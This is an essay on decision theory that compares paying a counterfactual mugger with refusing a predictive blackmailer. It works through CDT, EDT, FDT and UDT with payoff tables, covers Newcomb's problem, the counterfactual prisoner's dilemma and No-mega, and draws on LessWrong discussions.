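# Why pay a counterfactual mugger and refuse a blackmailer? Fixed and engineered losing branches

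## Policies, predictors and branches

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. Part of the field deals with predictors, agents who forecast what you would do in some situation and act on the forecast before you do anything. Counterfactual mugging and predictive blackmail are two thought experiments about predictors. Many people who apply the same theory to both pay in the first and refuse to pay in the second.

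The coin story comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfectly honest predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Omega explains that it would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

In the other story, a blackmailer has damaging information about you and threatens to release it unless you pay. Releasing it would hurt her too, so she makes the threat only when she predicts that you will pay. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which you have just received the threat, and paying costs $1,000 while refusing costs $1,000,000.

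Paying Omega brings nothing back, because the coin has already landed. People pay anyway because being the sort of person who pays is worth $10,000 on heads. Refusing the blackmailer once she has made the threat means taking the larger loss, and people refuse because she leaves refusers alone. In both stories, the reasoning is that you should accept a loss now because of what your policy does elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't settle which loss to accept, and the stories are superficially similar, since each has a predictor asking for money in a bad situation. The obvious difference is that a coin put you in the first situation, while the blackmailer put you in the second because she expected you to pay. We need more exact terms to determine whether that difference justifies paying Omega and refusing the blackmailer, and which part of it matters.

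### Acts and policies

An act is what you do in the situation you are actually in, while a policy is a rule that fixes what you do in every situation you might face. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. An agent that could make either of two observations, and has two actions available after each, therefore has four policies to choose from.

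Usually, if you pick the best act after each observation, you end up following the best policy. Choosing by policy can lead to a different act when somebody responds to your policy before you act. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing by policy then has the advantage, because a policy-chooser can always adopt the policy of doing whatever looks best after the observation, but an agent that only compares acts after observing cannot always imitate the policy-chooser. Their argument measures success by the probabilities the agent held beforehand, so a critic who thinks the agent should judge by what it knows now can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion.

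### Four theories and Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and introduced to philosophy by Robert Nozick in 1969. You face two boxes, A and B, and may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted that you would take B alone, and has left it empty otherwise.

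Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected payoff. To work out those effects, it supposes that it performs the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause. The prediction has already been made, so the agent treats the contents of box B as fixed. If p is its probability that B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore two-boxes, a good predictor foresees this, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000. CDT's recommendation can change if the agent can commit early enough to influence the prediction. But as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer observe in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment would help. They also examine a way for CDT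 to recommend one-boxing after all. Suppose the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, and the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. If it gives that an even chance, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected payoff given that choice, treating the choice as evidence about the rest of the world. One-boxing is strong evidence that B is full, so its value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes. At 75% accuracy, Cooper and colleagues give values of $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing, and with these prizes one-boxing stays ahead until accuracy falls to about 50.05%. The usual objection to EDT, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, is that it recommends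 "managing the news", or choosing an act because it goes along with something good, even where the act does nothing to produce it.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results. They illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, yet it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stays the same. A good predictor has, in effect, a copy of your decision procedure in her head. When an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it therefore imagines the prediction changing too, and it calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and hold that it excludes mere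 correlation. They admit that nobody has a general method for inferring from observation what depends on a decision procedure in this way, and they call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It tells an agent to find the policy that is best by the probabilities it held before observing anything, and then to follow that policy whatever it observes. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this literature appeared, contrasts this with CDT and EDT, which pick the best act by the beliefs the agent holds after observing. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so policy and act coincide and UDT one-boxes. The difference between policy and act matters if box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it only if she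 predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If you do see both full, CDT and EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes, while UDT and FDT leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, which brings it close to UDT, and "updateless" is commonly used for any reasoning of this kind.

Many philosophers think that leaving the $1,000 is a mistake. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, though he accepts that nearly all of those who irrationally take one box end up richer. On this view, the predictor has arranged to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she rewards an act anyone can perform, however the agent arrives at it. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in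 it, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to construct. They concede that they have no satisfactory formal definition of fairness, so the claim rests on examples.

### The value of a policy

Whether or not updateless reasoning is correct, its advice comes from a calculation that anyone can check. The value of a policy is the sum, over all the branches, of probability times payoff:

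V(π) = Σ P(b | π) × U(b, π)

Here π is the policy, b is a branch (one of the ways events could go), P(b | π) is the probability that the branch would have if π were your policy, and U(b, π) is what you would get in it. The probabilities are those you held before observing anything. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem has two branches, "B is full" and "B is empty", and four policies:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Value of the policy |
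|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

Under the policy in the top row, the box is full with probability 0.99, which contributes $990,000 to the expected payoff. The box is empty with probability 0.01, and taking both boxes then yields $1,000, which adds $10. The policy gives up $1,000 whenever the box is full, but it is still better because it raises the probability of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99.

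So the policy appears twice in the formula. It can change the payoffs, the probabilities or, as here, both. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, make the same division. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds only to what the learner actually does. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe environments in which rewards, or the transitions between states, may depend directly on the learner's policy. They take the idea from Bell, Linsefors and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021).

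Whether a policy changes payoffs or probabilities depends partly on how finely we divide the possible histories. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where E runs over complete histories of everything the agent cares about and M is the probability of a history given the policy. Here the policy affects only the probabilities, because a complete history already includes what the agent does and gets. If we group the histories into a few broad branches, some of the policy's effect appears as changes in the branches' payoffs.

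We can also divide the original Newcomb's problem into the branches "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", which have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 for every policy. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, but the policy now affects only the payoffs in each branch. Whether a branch has a fixed probability therefore depends on how we divide up the branches, even though the value of a policy does not.

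### Exogenous and engineered branches

The losing branch is the one in which you pay and gain nothing further, or in which somebody threatens you. To classify it, we have to describe it by the situation you find yourself in ("Omega asks you for $100", "a threat arrives"), without saying whether anyone forecast you correctly. A branch b is then exogenous if P(b | π) is the same for every policy π and nobody's forecast of your policy helps determine whether b occurs. For example, a fair coin lands tails equally often for payers, whose policy is to pay when asked, and refusers, whose policy is not to. The policy may still change the payoffs on heads or tails.

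"Engineered" is a less tidy word. In the usual sense somebody brings the branch about, or makes it more likely, because of how she expects you to respond. That description runs together two things:

- Somebody intended the branch. She wanted you in that situation, typically in order to get something from you.
- The probability of the branch responds to your policy, so that P(b | π) is higher for some policies than for others.

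In the blackmail story, the blackmailer intends your predicament and its probability depends on your policy, since she wants the money and threatens only those she expects to pay. Either condition can hold without the other. Newcomb's predictor leaves box B empty for 99% of two-boxers and 1% of one-boxers, so the probability of an empty box depends strongly on policy, but she has no motive in the story. An extortionist who wants your money but is no better than chance at telling payers from refusers does intend your predicament, but no change in your policy would make it less likely.

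"Responds" also needs care, because a probability can correlate with your choices without depending on them. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that makes people enjoy smoking and separately gives them cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, but resolving not to smoke wouldn't change the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a predictor differs from a lesion because the predictor models the agent and reasons about what the agent will do. P(b | π) should therefore be read as including the effect of your policy on predictions of it, but excluding mere correlation. Someone who follows EDT would draw this line elsewhere or wouldn't draw it.

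The formula includes terms for probability and payoff but not for motive. If the value of a policy is the whole reason for paying Omega or refusing a blackmailer, then a predictor's motives can matter only through the probabilities and payoffs that accompany them. A blackmailer's greed, for instance, would matter because it leads her to seek out people who pay. Anyone who thinks a threat deserves refusal because it was intended as a threat needs a further principle to justify that view.

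## Counterfactual mugging with a fair coin

Nesov set up his coin story so that paying Omega could bring you nothing, and most of its details rule out an easy answer. Omega is honest, so you can't refuse by doubting what it says. You will never see Omega again, so you can't pay for the sake of your reputation or to do better next time. You also have no chance to prepare, because you learn about the deal and the result of the toss together. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov points out that someone who heard about the deal beforehand could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she failed to pay. Refusing would then cost her ten times as much as paying.

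Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world. If the toss depended on such an event, a real copy of you would see heads in another world, and you might pay for that copy's sake. Nesov's coin lands tails in practically all of these worlds, so practically no copy of you exists to collect the $10,000.

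The idea is a little older than Nesov's post. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who in 2007 reported a similar case from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Every day a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. She can give the beggar a penny or keep it. The god gives her a gold coin, but only if she would have given the penny had she met a beggar instead. Von Korff proposed that you should choose now the plan for all your future decisions that maximises your expected payoff, and then stick to it, so the traveller should give the penny. Since she is on the road every day, a generous traveller does eventually collect some gold, whereas Nesov's case has only one toss, so someone asked to pay has no later chance of a reward.

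### What paying is worth

The two policies compare as follows:

| Coin | Probability | A payer gets | A refuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |

The payer's policy is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the refuser's is worth nothing. For other coins and other stakes, let h be the chance of heads, R the reward and c the price. Paying is then the better policy if

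h × R > (1 − h) × c

or, solving for h, if h is greater than c / (R + c). With Nesov's stakes the break-even chance of heads is 100 / 10,100, or about 0.99%. Even if the coin landed heads only once in a hundred tosses, the payer's policy would still come out ahead, though only by a dollar.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose that on heads it predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability a, so that payers get the reward with probability a and refusers get it by mistake with probability 1 − a. With a fair coin, paying is better if (2a − 1) × $10,000 is more than $100, so a must exceed 50.5%.

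In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, your policy changed the probability that the box was full. Here, a policy of paying rather than refusing changes only the payoffs, from $0 to $10,000 on heads and from $0 to −$100 on tails. The losing branch is exogenous because Omega asks for the $100 equally often whether your policy is to pay or refuse.

This depends on how Omega came to offer the deal. As one commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* noticed, Omega must have decided to make the bet without being influenced by advance knowledge of the coin. If Omega would have come up with the deal only after foreseeing tails, it would never have paid a reward on heads, and the $5,000 that heads contributes to the calculation disappears.

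### The coin has already landed

A refuser can accept every figure in the table. She can agree that she would have missed out on $10,000 had the coin landed heads, and that she would have signed up for the deal before the toss. But she now knows that the coin landed tails. Her probabilities are 0 for heads and 1 for tails, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. CDT and EDT both use these probabilities, so both recommend refusing. Paying might well be good evidence that Omega would have rewarded her on heads, but EDT gives that reward no weight once she knows the coin landed tails.

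Several people made this point in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*. One said he would have agreed while the chances were even, but had no reason to agree now that they were one and zero. Another objected to the talk of precommitment. You can only precommit before the toss, and Omega's game rewards people who would have done so, but Omega asks for a commitment made afterwards. The person who makes it knows something her earlier self didn't, and rational people are supposed to use what they know.

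Repeating the $4,950 calculation does not answer this. The calculation gives heads a weight of one half, so it already assumes that a branch you know to be unreal should have some weight, which is the point in dispute. Unlike a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, a payer can't point to her winnings either. Anyone who is asked to pay ends up $100 richer by refusing, and Nesov himself asks whether giving up the money is "an example of winning".

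Refusing also becomes more attractive as the stakes rise, although the condition for paying depends only on the ratio of the loss to the reward. One commenter imagined an Omega that asks you to murder 15 people because the coin landed tails, and that would have explained how to build safe artificial intelligence if it had landed heads. Another replied that anyone who thinks she is in this position has more likely gone insane. That is a good reason to doubt that you have met Omega, but it doesn't settle what you should do if you have.

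The discomfort can also build slowly. In a case from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000 every week to anyone it predicted would pay every week on tails. If the value of money to you never changes, every visit looks the same as the first when judged from before the toss, so an updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 because of a coin whose result it has known for almost two years. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* predicts that many people who would happily pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth.

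### Consistency with your earlier self

The usual reply is that someone who refuses is in conflict with herself. Unexpected news can be a good reason to change a plan, but if she had thought about the deal beforehand, she would have considered tails and still decided to pay. A commenter, MBlume, proposed that for a rational agent, "what would you do in this situation?" and "what would you like to precommit to doing in it?" should be the same question. The comments under *Counterfactual Mugging* also include a more practical argument from someone working on AI systems that can modify themselves. Any system that would refuse Omega, and can foresee such situations, will modify itself to pay, so the followers of a decision theory that recommends refusing would abandon it.

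Refusers can regret their policy too. Suppose Omega tells you that the coin landed heads, and that it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse on tails. You would wish you were a payer. Before the toss, a refuser is as likely to end up with this regret as a payer is to regret losing $100, and the refuser's regret is over a hundred times as much money.

This gives you a good reason to arrange to pay the Omegas you might meet in future. But in Nesov's problem you haven't arranged anything, and the 2023 post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* argues that self-modification then gives you no reason to pay. If Omega is already asking for the money when you first think about such deals, you have no earlier commitment to keep, and making one now would cost you $100. MBlume's rule is to do what you would have committed to, so it does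 cover this case, but a refuser will want to know why a commitment she never made should bind her.

The post also shows that the effect of this kind of commitment depends on the decision theory an agent starts with. Suppose you commit to acting updatelessly, and Omega then asks for $100 but tells you that it made its prediction before you committed. An agent who started with CDT would have no reason to pay, because the commitment could not have caused the prediction. An agent who started with EDT could still pay, because making the commitment is evidence about what Omega had predicted.

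If you have had no chance to commit yourself, you might still have other reasons to pay. The simplest is that you care about what happens in the world where the coin landed heads, even though you are not in it. This is easiest to understand if you think that world exists, but Nesov makes the coin deterministic to rule this out. You could also care about a world that doesn't exist, but then whether to pay depends on what you value. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* accepts this consequence, saying that an agent doesn't need to give up the $100 if its values and initial probabilities never covered the heads worlds.

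You might also be a simulation that Omega is running to find out what you would do. Suppose you give this probability s, and you care about the real person whose reward depends on your answer. Paying then has an expected benefit of s × $10,000 and an expected cost of (1 − s) × $100, so you should pay if s is above about 1%, the same break-even point as for the coin. But if you are a simulation, the real coin landed heads, and you have heard that it landed tails. The 2023 post acknowledges that this conflicts with Omega being honest. It also notes that Omega might simulate someone who reasons as you do but has different goals and so wouldn't care about earning you $10,000.

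The post treats a more general argument as the most persuasive. An agent that updates on its observations sometimes has to decide what its own existence, or its being in a particular position, is evidence for. Combining some theories about such evidence with CDT or EDT leads the agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. An agent that doesn't update avoids this problem. This might be a good reason to become updateless in general, but it does very little to explain why you should pay Omega in particular.

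Some people's willingness to pay may come from ordinary ideas about debt. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a prize contest that comes to your street with two $100 tickets left, one of them worth $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Two people said they would pay him, and one added that the ticket had been worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others answered that you want to stay friends with Bob and would like him to do the same again. Bob might also have given you a winning ticket even if he had expected you not to repay him for a losing one. So the case doesn't tell us much about Omega, who has no relationship with you and would have kept the money if it had expected you not to pay.

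### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently thought of a case in which ignoring the other branch seems to be a mistake even by a refuser's own standards. It takes its name from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray. Here the other prisoner is the person you would have been had the coin landed differently. As Leong describes it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four policies:

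| Policy | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This amounts to two counterfactual muggings. Whatever you would do on heads, being willing to pay on tails costs you $100 on tails and earns you $10,000 on heads, and the same is true with heads and tails swapped. Someone who always pays therefore ends up $9,900 better off than someone who never does, however the coin lands, whereas in Nesov's problem a payer who sees tails does worse than a refuser. If you ignore the other branch because you know it's unreal, you will refuse on both heads and tails, so you are certain to get nothing.

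Leong later changed the stakes to make this more vivid. In the refined version, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you the result and asks for $1. If Omega predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to you. One commenter said that he would refuse anyway, since the other outcome doesn't exist and he doesn't care about it. Another replied that the prediction does exist in the actual world, and that anyone who announces that he would refuse can work out what Omega has written.

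That answer is right, but it makes the case much less useful for defending payment in Nesov's problem. If someone updates on the coin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, she can see heads and reason that she would have thought the same way on tails, because the side of the coin makes no difference to the argument. So if she pays now, Omega will almost certainly have predicted that she would have paid on tails, and she will get her $10,000 in the actual world, without needing to care about the other one. She has no such reason to pay in Nesov's problem, because no prediction can earn her anything once the coin has landed tails. She can therefore pay in Leong and cousin_it's case and refuse in Nesov's without contradicting herself.

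Her two decisions would still go together almost every time if we tried to weaken the link between them by making the requests unequal. If Omega asked for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, someone might pay on heads without being bound to pay on tails, but it is hard to see why a person who would give up $100 for a prize of $10,000 should hesitate at $200.

The case is unlikely to persuade a two-boxer either. She treats the prediction as fixed, as she does in Newcomb's problem, and keeps the $100. She will probably get no prize, but she already accepts that kind of result. So a person's answer to the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma mostly follows from their answer to Newcomb's problem. For one-boxers, the case does show that what you would do in an unreal branch can matter, because somebody may have made a real prediction about it. Paying the counterfactual mugger takes a further step, because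 the payment benefits you only in a branch you know to be unreal.

### No-mega

So far, only Omega has rewarded you based on what you would do on tails. A commenter called Caspian questioned this by inventing No-mega, a predictor as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. It doesn't ask you for anything, so you have no decision to make when you meet it.

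Caspian then imagines a box with a number q written on it. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability q, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Before opening the box, you choose a policy. A payer gets nothing from No-mega and an expected $4,950 from Omega, while a refuser gets $10,000 from No-mega and nothing from Omega. Paying is therefore better if

(1 − q) × $4,950 > q × $10,000

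which holds if q is below 4,950 / 14,950, or about 0.33. Another commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* worked this out with a reward of 10 and a price of 1 and got 9/29, or about 0.31. However small we make the price, the threshold never rises above one third, because Omega gives out its reward only on heads and No-mega gives it out every time. Omega therefore has to be about twice as likely as No-mega before paying is worthwhile. If you thought the two equally likely, you should refuse, since the payer's policy would be worth $2,475 and the refuser's $5,000.

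No-mega's prize also need not be the same size as Omega's. In a variant that another commenter called "counter-counterfactual mugging", a predictor empties your bank account if you have committed to paying Omega and gives you $1 million if you haven't. Even ignoring the loss of the bank account, refusing becomes the better policy if the probability of such a predictor is above about 0.5%. But we can equally well imagine a predictor that gives $1 million to payers. If the two predictors are equally likely and offer the same sums, they cancel out, and paying Omega keeps its original $4,950 advantage.

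Yudkowsky replied to Caspian that he himself would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. So he would get No-mega's money if it asked what he would do if he knew about it, but not if it asked what he would do if he didn't. An updateless policy can indeed tell you to pay when you know only of Omega and to refuse when you know that No-mega is around, but Caspian's No-mega asks about someone who has never met it. Nesov's first answer has a similar gap. He wrote that you commit only to paying in exactly the situation he described, not to giving $100 to anyone who asks, but No-mega withholds the $10,000 from anyone with that policy.

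No-mega still matters to an updateless agent when Omega appears, even if the agent has no evidence that a No-mega is watching. No-mega could reward refusers in worlds where Omega never appears, by predicting what they would have done if Omega had appeared. An updateless agent has to count those worlds as well.

Nesov gives a better answer in the discussion of *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a later post about this problem. His answer is that the thought experiment stipulates which predictor exists, and Omega is made trustworthy to keep other possibilities out of the agent's calculation. He regards thought experiments as tests of particular features of a decision theory, so if somebody's initial probabilities favoured predictors like No-mega, he would change the thought experiment to stop those predictors from interfering.

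The post's author replied with a dilemma. An agent comes to believe in Omega only after meeting it, but an updateless agent isn't supposed to change its policy in response to what it observes. If the agent can use the fact that Omega exists, why can't it also use the fact that the coin landed tails? If it can use neither, it should follow whatever policy was best by its original probabilities, which may not be to pay.

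You can also imagine an intermediate state of knowledge, which includes the rules of Omega's game but not the result of the toss, and choose the policy that is best from there. Nobody in the story is ever in this state, since you learn the rules and the result at the same time, but from it the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. That is enough for Nesov's purpose, because it shows that updateless reasoning recommends paying when Omega is the only predictor and the coin is fair. However, someone who has really met Omega and wants advice still needs to know why she should set aside what she has learned about the coin and keep what she has learned about Omega. Updateless decision theory doesn't explain this, because it requires her to set aside both.

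*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* generalizes the same difficulty. In thought experiments, an updateless agent usually starts with probabilities that match the description of the problem. A realistic agent would have started with very broad ones and learned about its surroundings over time. In the essay's example, an agent initially gave a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update. The agent actually lives on Earth and has met Omega. If Omega was certain to turn up on Earth, a reward of more than $4,950 from the lizards is enough to make the agent refuse to pay, even though it can see that there are no lizards.

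One remedy in the essay is to let the agent treat a fact as open at first but eventually update on it. The agent would then stop paying the Omega that returns every week with the same toss, but the author hopes it could still learn to pay when every visit comes with a new coin. This remedy brings back the old conflict, because the agent can foresee that it will stop paying and would prefer to be built differently. An imaginary critic in the essay raises this objection, and the author answers that an agent with very broad initial probabilities may have good reason not to trust them that far.

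A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asks whether this problem is special to updateless agents. Someone who updates in the ordinary way might start with a strong belief that a god will reward her after death for never eating apples, and she would then avoid apples all her life. Reasonable initial probabilities would fix her problem, and perhaps the updateless agent's too. They would certainly help, but the updateless agent depends on them much more heavily. The apple-avoider is stuck because nothing she sees during her life counts against her god. If she had started with a belief in Lizard World, looking at the Earth would have corrected her. An updateless agent who sees the same evidence will still refuse Omega for the sake of the lizards.

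## Blackmail by a predictor who threatens only those who would pay

Omega asks payers and refusers for $100 equally often, because a coin decides when it asks. A blackmailer can choose whom to threaten, and if she can predict who would pay, she has a reason to leave the others alone. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a blackmailer in a problem they call mechanical blackmail, which they take from Soares and Fallenstein.

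The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and you. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of you $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only you can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She would like the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that you will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The program sends you a letter when it starts, and you have just received that letter.

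An ordinary blackmailer might back down if you refused, since carrying out the threat would hurt her and no longer gain her anything. This one can't, because the program will carry out the threat even if she changes her mind. The harm to her also gives her a reason to care what you would do. If she lost nothing when people refused, she could threaten everyone.

### What payers and refusers get

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Loss after a threat | Value of the policy |
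|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If you would pay, the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and you lose $1,000. If you would refuse, she foresees that the program would ruin her and doesn't start it. You would lose $1,000,000 if you refused after a threat, but you never receive one.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because by the time you decide, the program is running and you will lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of either theory would gladly buy a way to bind themselves to refuse, if offered one early enough. With these stakes, they would pay up to $1,000 for it.

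An FDT agent refuses. When she receives the letter, she reasons that if her decision procedure produced "pay", the blackmailer would threaten her and she would lose $1,000, whereas if it produced "refuse", the blackmailer would have foreseen this and never sent her a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she does respond to the letter, though she seems to ignore it. She uses it to identify the question she must answer, which is what her procedure should do on receiving a letter, but she doesn't assume that the letter would have come whatever the answer was.

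If the blackmailer is perfect, no refuser ever acts on this reasoning. Anyone who receives the letter will pay, whatever she is thinking at the time. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT judges the act of refusing by a situation in which the agent refuses nothing, since nobody has threatened her. He concludes that the theory can't be comparing what would happen if she performed each act. That seems right, but it isn't a problem for someone choosing a policy, because a policy of refusing can be valuable by preventing the threat, so that you never have to carry the policy out.

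When the blackmailer is perfect, refusers can also argue that every one of them ends up $1,000 richer than every payer. Like a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, a refuser can point to her money, and she doesn't have to care about any branch she knows to be unreal. People who would pay Omega can't make this argument, because half of them see tails and end up $100 poorer than they would have been as refusers. But if the blackmailer can make mistakes, some refusers receive letters and lose $1,000,000, and they can't make the argument either.

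### Raising a payoff and lowering a probability

In December 2010, Nesov asked in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* whether blackmail is a distinct kind of decision problem. He suspected that people call something blackmail when their minds have already concluded, by some process they don't understand, that they shouldn't cooperate. In that case, the rule "don't give in to blackmail" would be little help, since you would need to know whether to give in before you could recognise the blackmail.

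In the comments, Nesov gave a more definite answer by comparing blackmail with counterfactual mugging. In both, he said, you give something up in the actual world for the sake of counterfactual worlds. In the mugging you do this to raise the payoff in those worlds, while in blackmail you do it to shift probability from the actual world to the counterfactual ones, which are better for you. He also said, more briefly, that you are facing blackmail if you wish it weren't happening, and that you should do whatever makes it as improbable as possible.

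Paying Omega and refusing the blackmailer are better policies for different reasons. Paying Omega raises your payoff on heads but doesn't change the probability of heads. Refusing the blackmailer raises the probability that you aren't threatened from 0 to 1 but doesn't change your payoff in that case, which is $0. Both policies make the losing branch worse, by $100 in the mugging and by $999,000 in the blackmail.

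As in Newcomb's problem, this contrast depends on how we divide the branches, and here we divide them by whether you receive a letter.

Nesov's comparison came out of a discussion about how blackmail differs from trade. One commenter suggested that the difference lies in what you want the other person to do before they approach you. If you give in to blackmailers, they will work harder to dig up dirt on you, whereas if you buy from traders, they will work harder to stock things you want. The commenter compared blackmail to an addiction. It is best not to be addicted, second best to be addicted and take the drug, and worst to be addicted and go without. But taking the drug keeps you addicted, so a compulsion to choose the worst option over the second best can help. If being addicted were better than not being addicted, the compulsion would be useless, and the situation would feel like trade.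 With blackmail, likewise, it is best not to be threatened, second best to be threatened and pay, and worst to be threatened and refuse.

Nesov agreed that you should care about how your policy influences the other person, even in possibilities that your observations have ruled out. He compared this to counterfactual mugging, but "with the other player instead of a fair coin". Unlike a coin, a player can decide differently because of your policy. Another commenter said that, in practice, you want the threatener to pick someone else and the trader to pick you.

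Someone objected that Nesov's definition also fits the blackmailer. Suppose she threatens to set off nuclear bombs that would kill you both. If you refuse, carrying out the threat makes things worse for her, but she commits to it to make you less likely to refuse. She gives something up in one world to make that world less probable, so by Nesov's definition she is the victim. The objector thought that many ordinary negotiations would count as blackmail too.

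Nesov answered that this leaves out some of the blackmailer's options, such as threatening no one, even victims who would give in. The blackmailer's decisions therefore affect the payoffs in the other worlds as well as their probabilities. A victim can affect only the probabilities, because she has nothing to decide if no threat comes. The objector asked for a worked example, Nesov replied that simple blackmail was one, and they didn't reach agreement.

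Nesov's answer works for mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer's only decision after writing the program is whether to start it. It works less well for a blackmailer who has already made a threat and only has to decide whether to carry it out. She is then in much the same position as her victim. Each can make a bad outcome worse to make it less likely, and if both commit to doing so without foreseeing the other's commitment, the bombs go off. Nesov has therefore described a kind of decision that either side may face, which is enough to distinguish refusing a blackmailer from paying Omega but not to identify which of the two people is the blackmailer.

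### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Real blackmailers sometimes threaten people who won't pay. Let p be the chance that the blackmailer threatens you if you are a payer, and r the chance that she threatens you if you are a refuser. These are the targeting probabilities. If the price is c and the threatened harm is D, a payer loses p × c on average and a refuser loses r × D. Refusing is the better policy if

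r × D < p × c

or, dividing both sides by p × D, if r / p is less than c / D. In mechanical blackmail the harm is 1,000 times the price, so you should refuse only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a thousandth as often as payers.

| Payers she threatens | Refusers she threatens | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
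| 100% | 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| 100% | 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| 50% | 0.09% | $500 | $900 | Pay |
| 99% | 1% | $990 | $10,000 | Pay |

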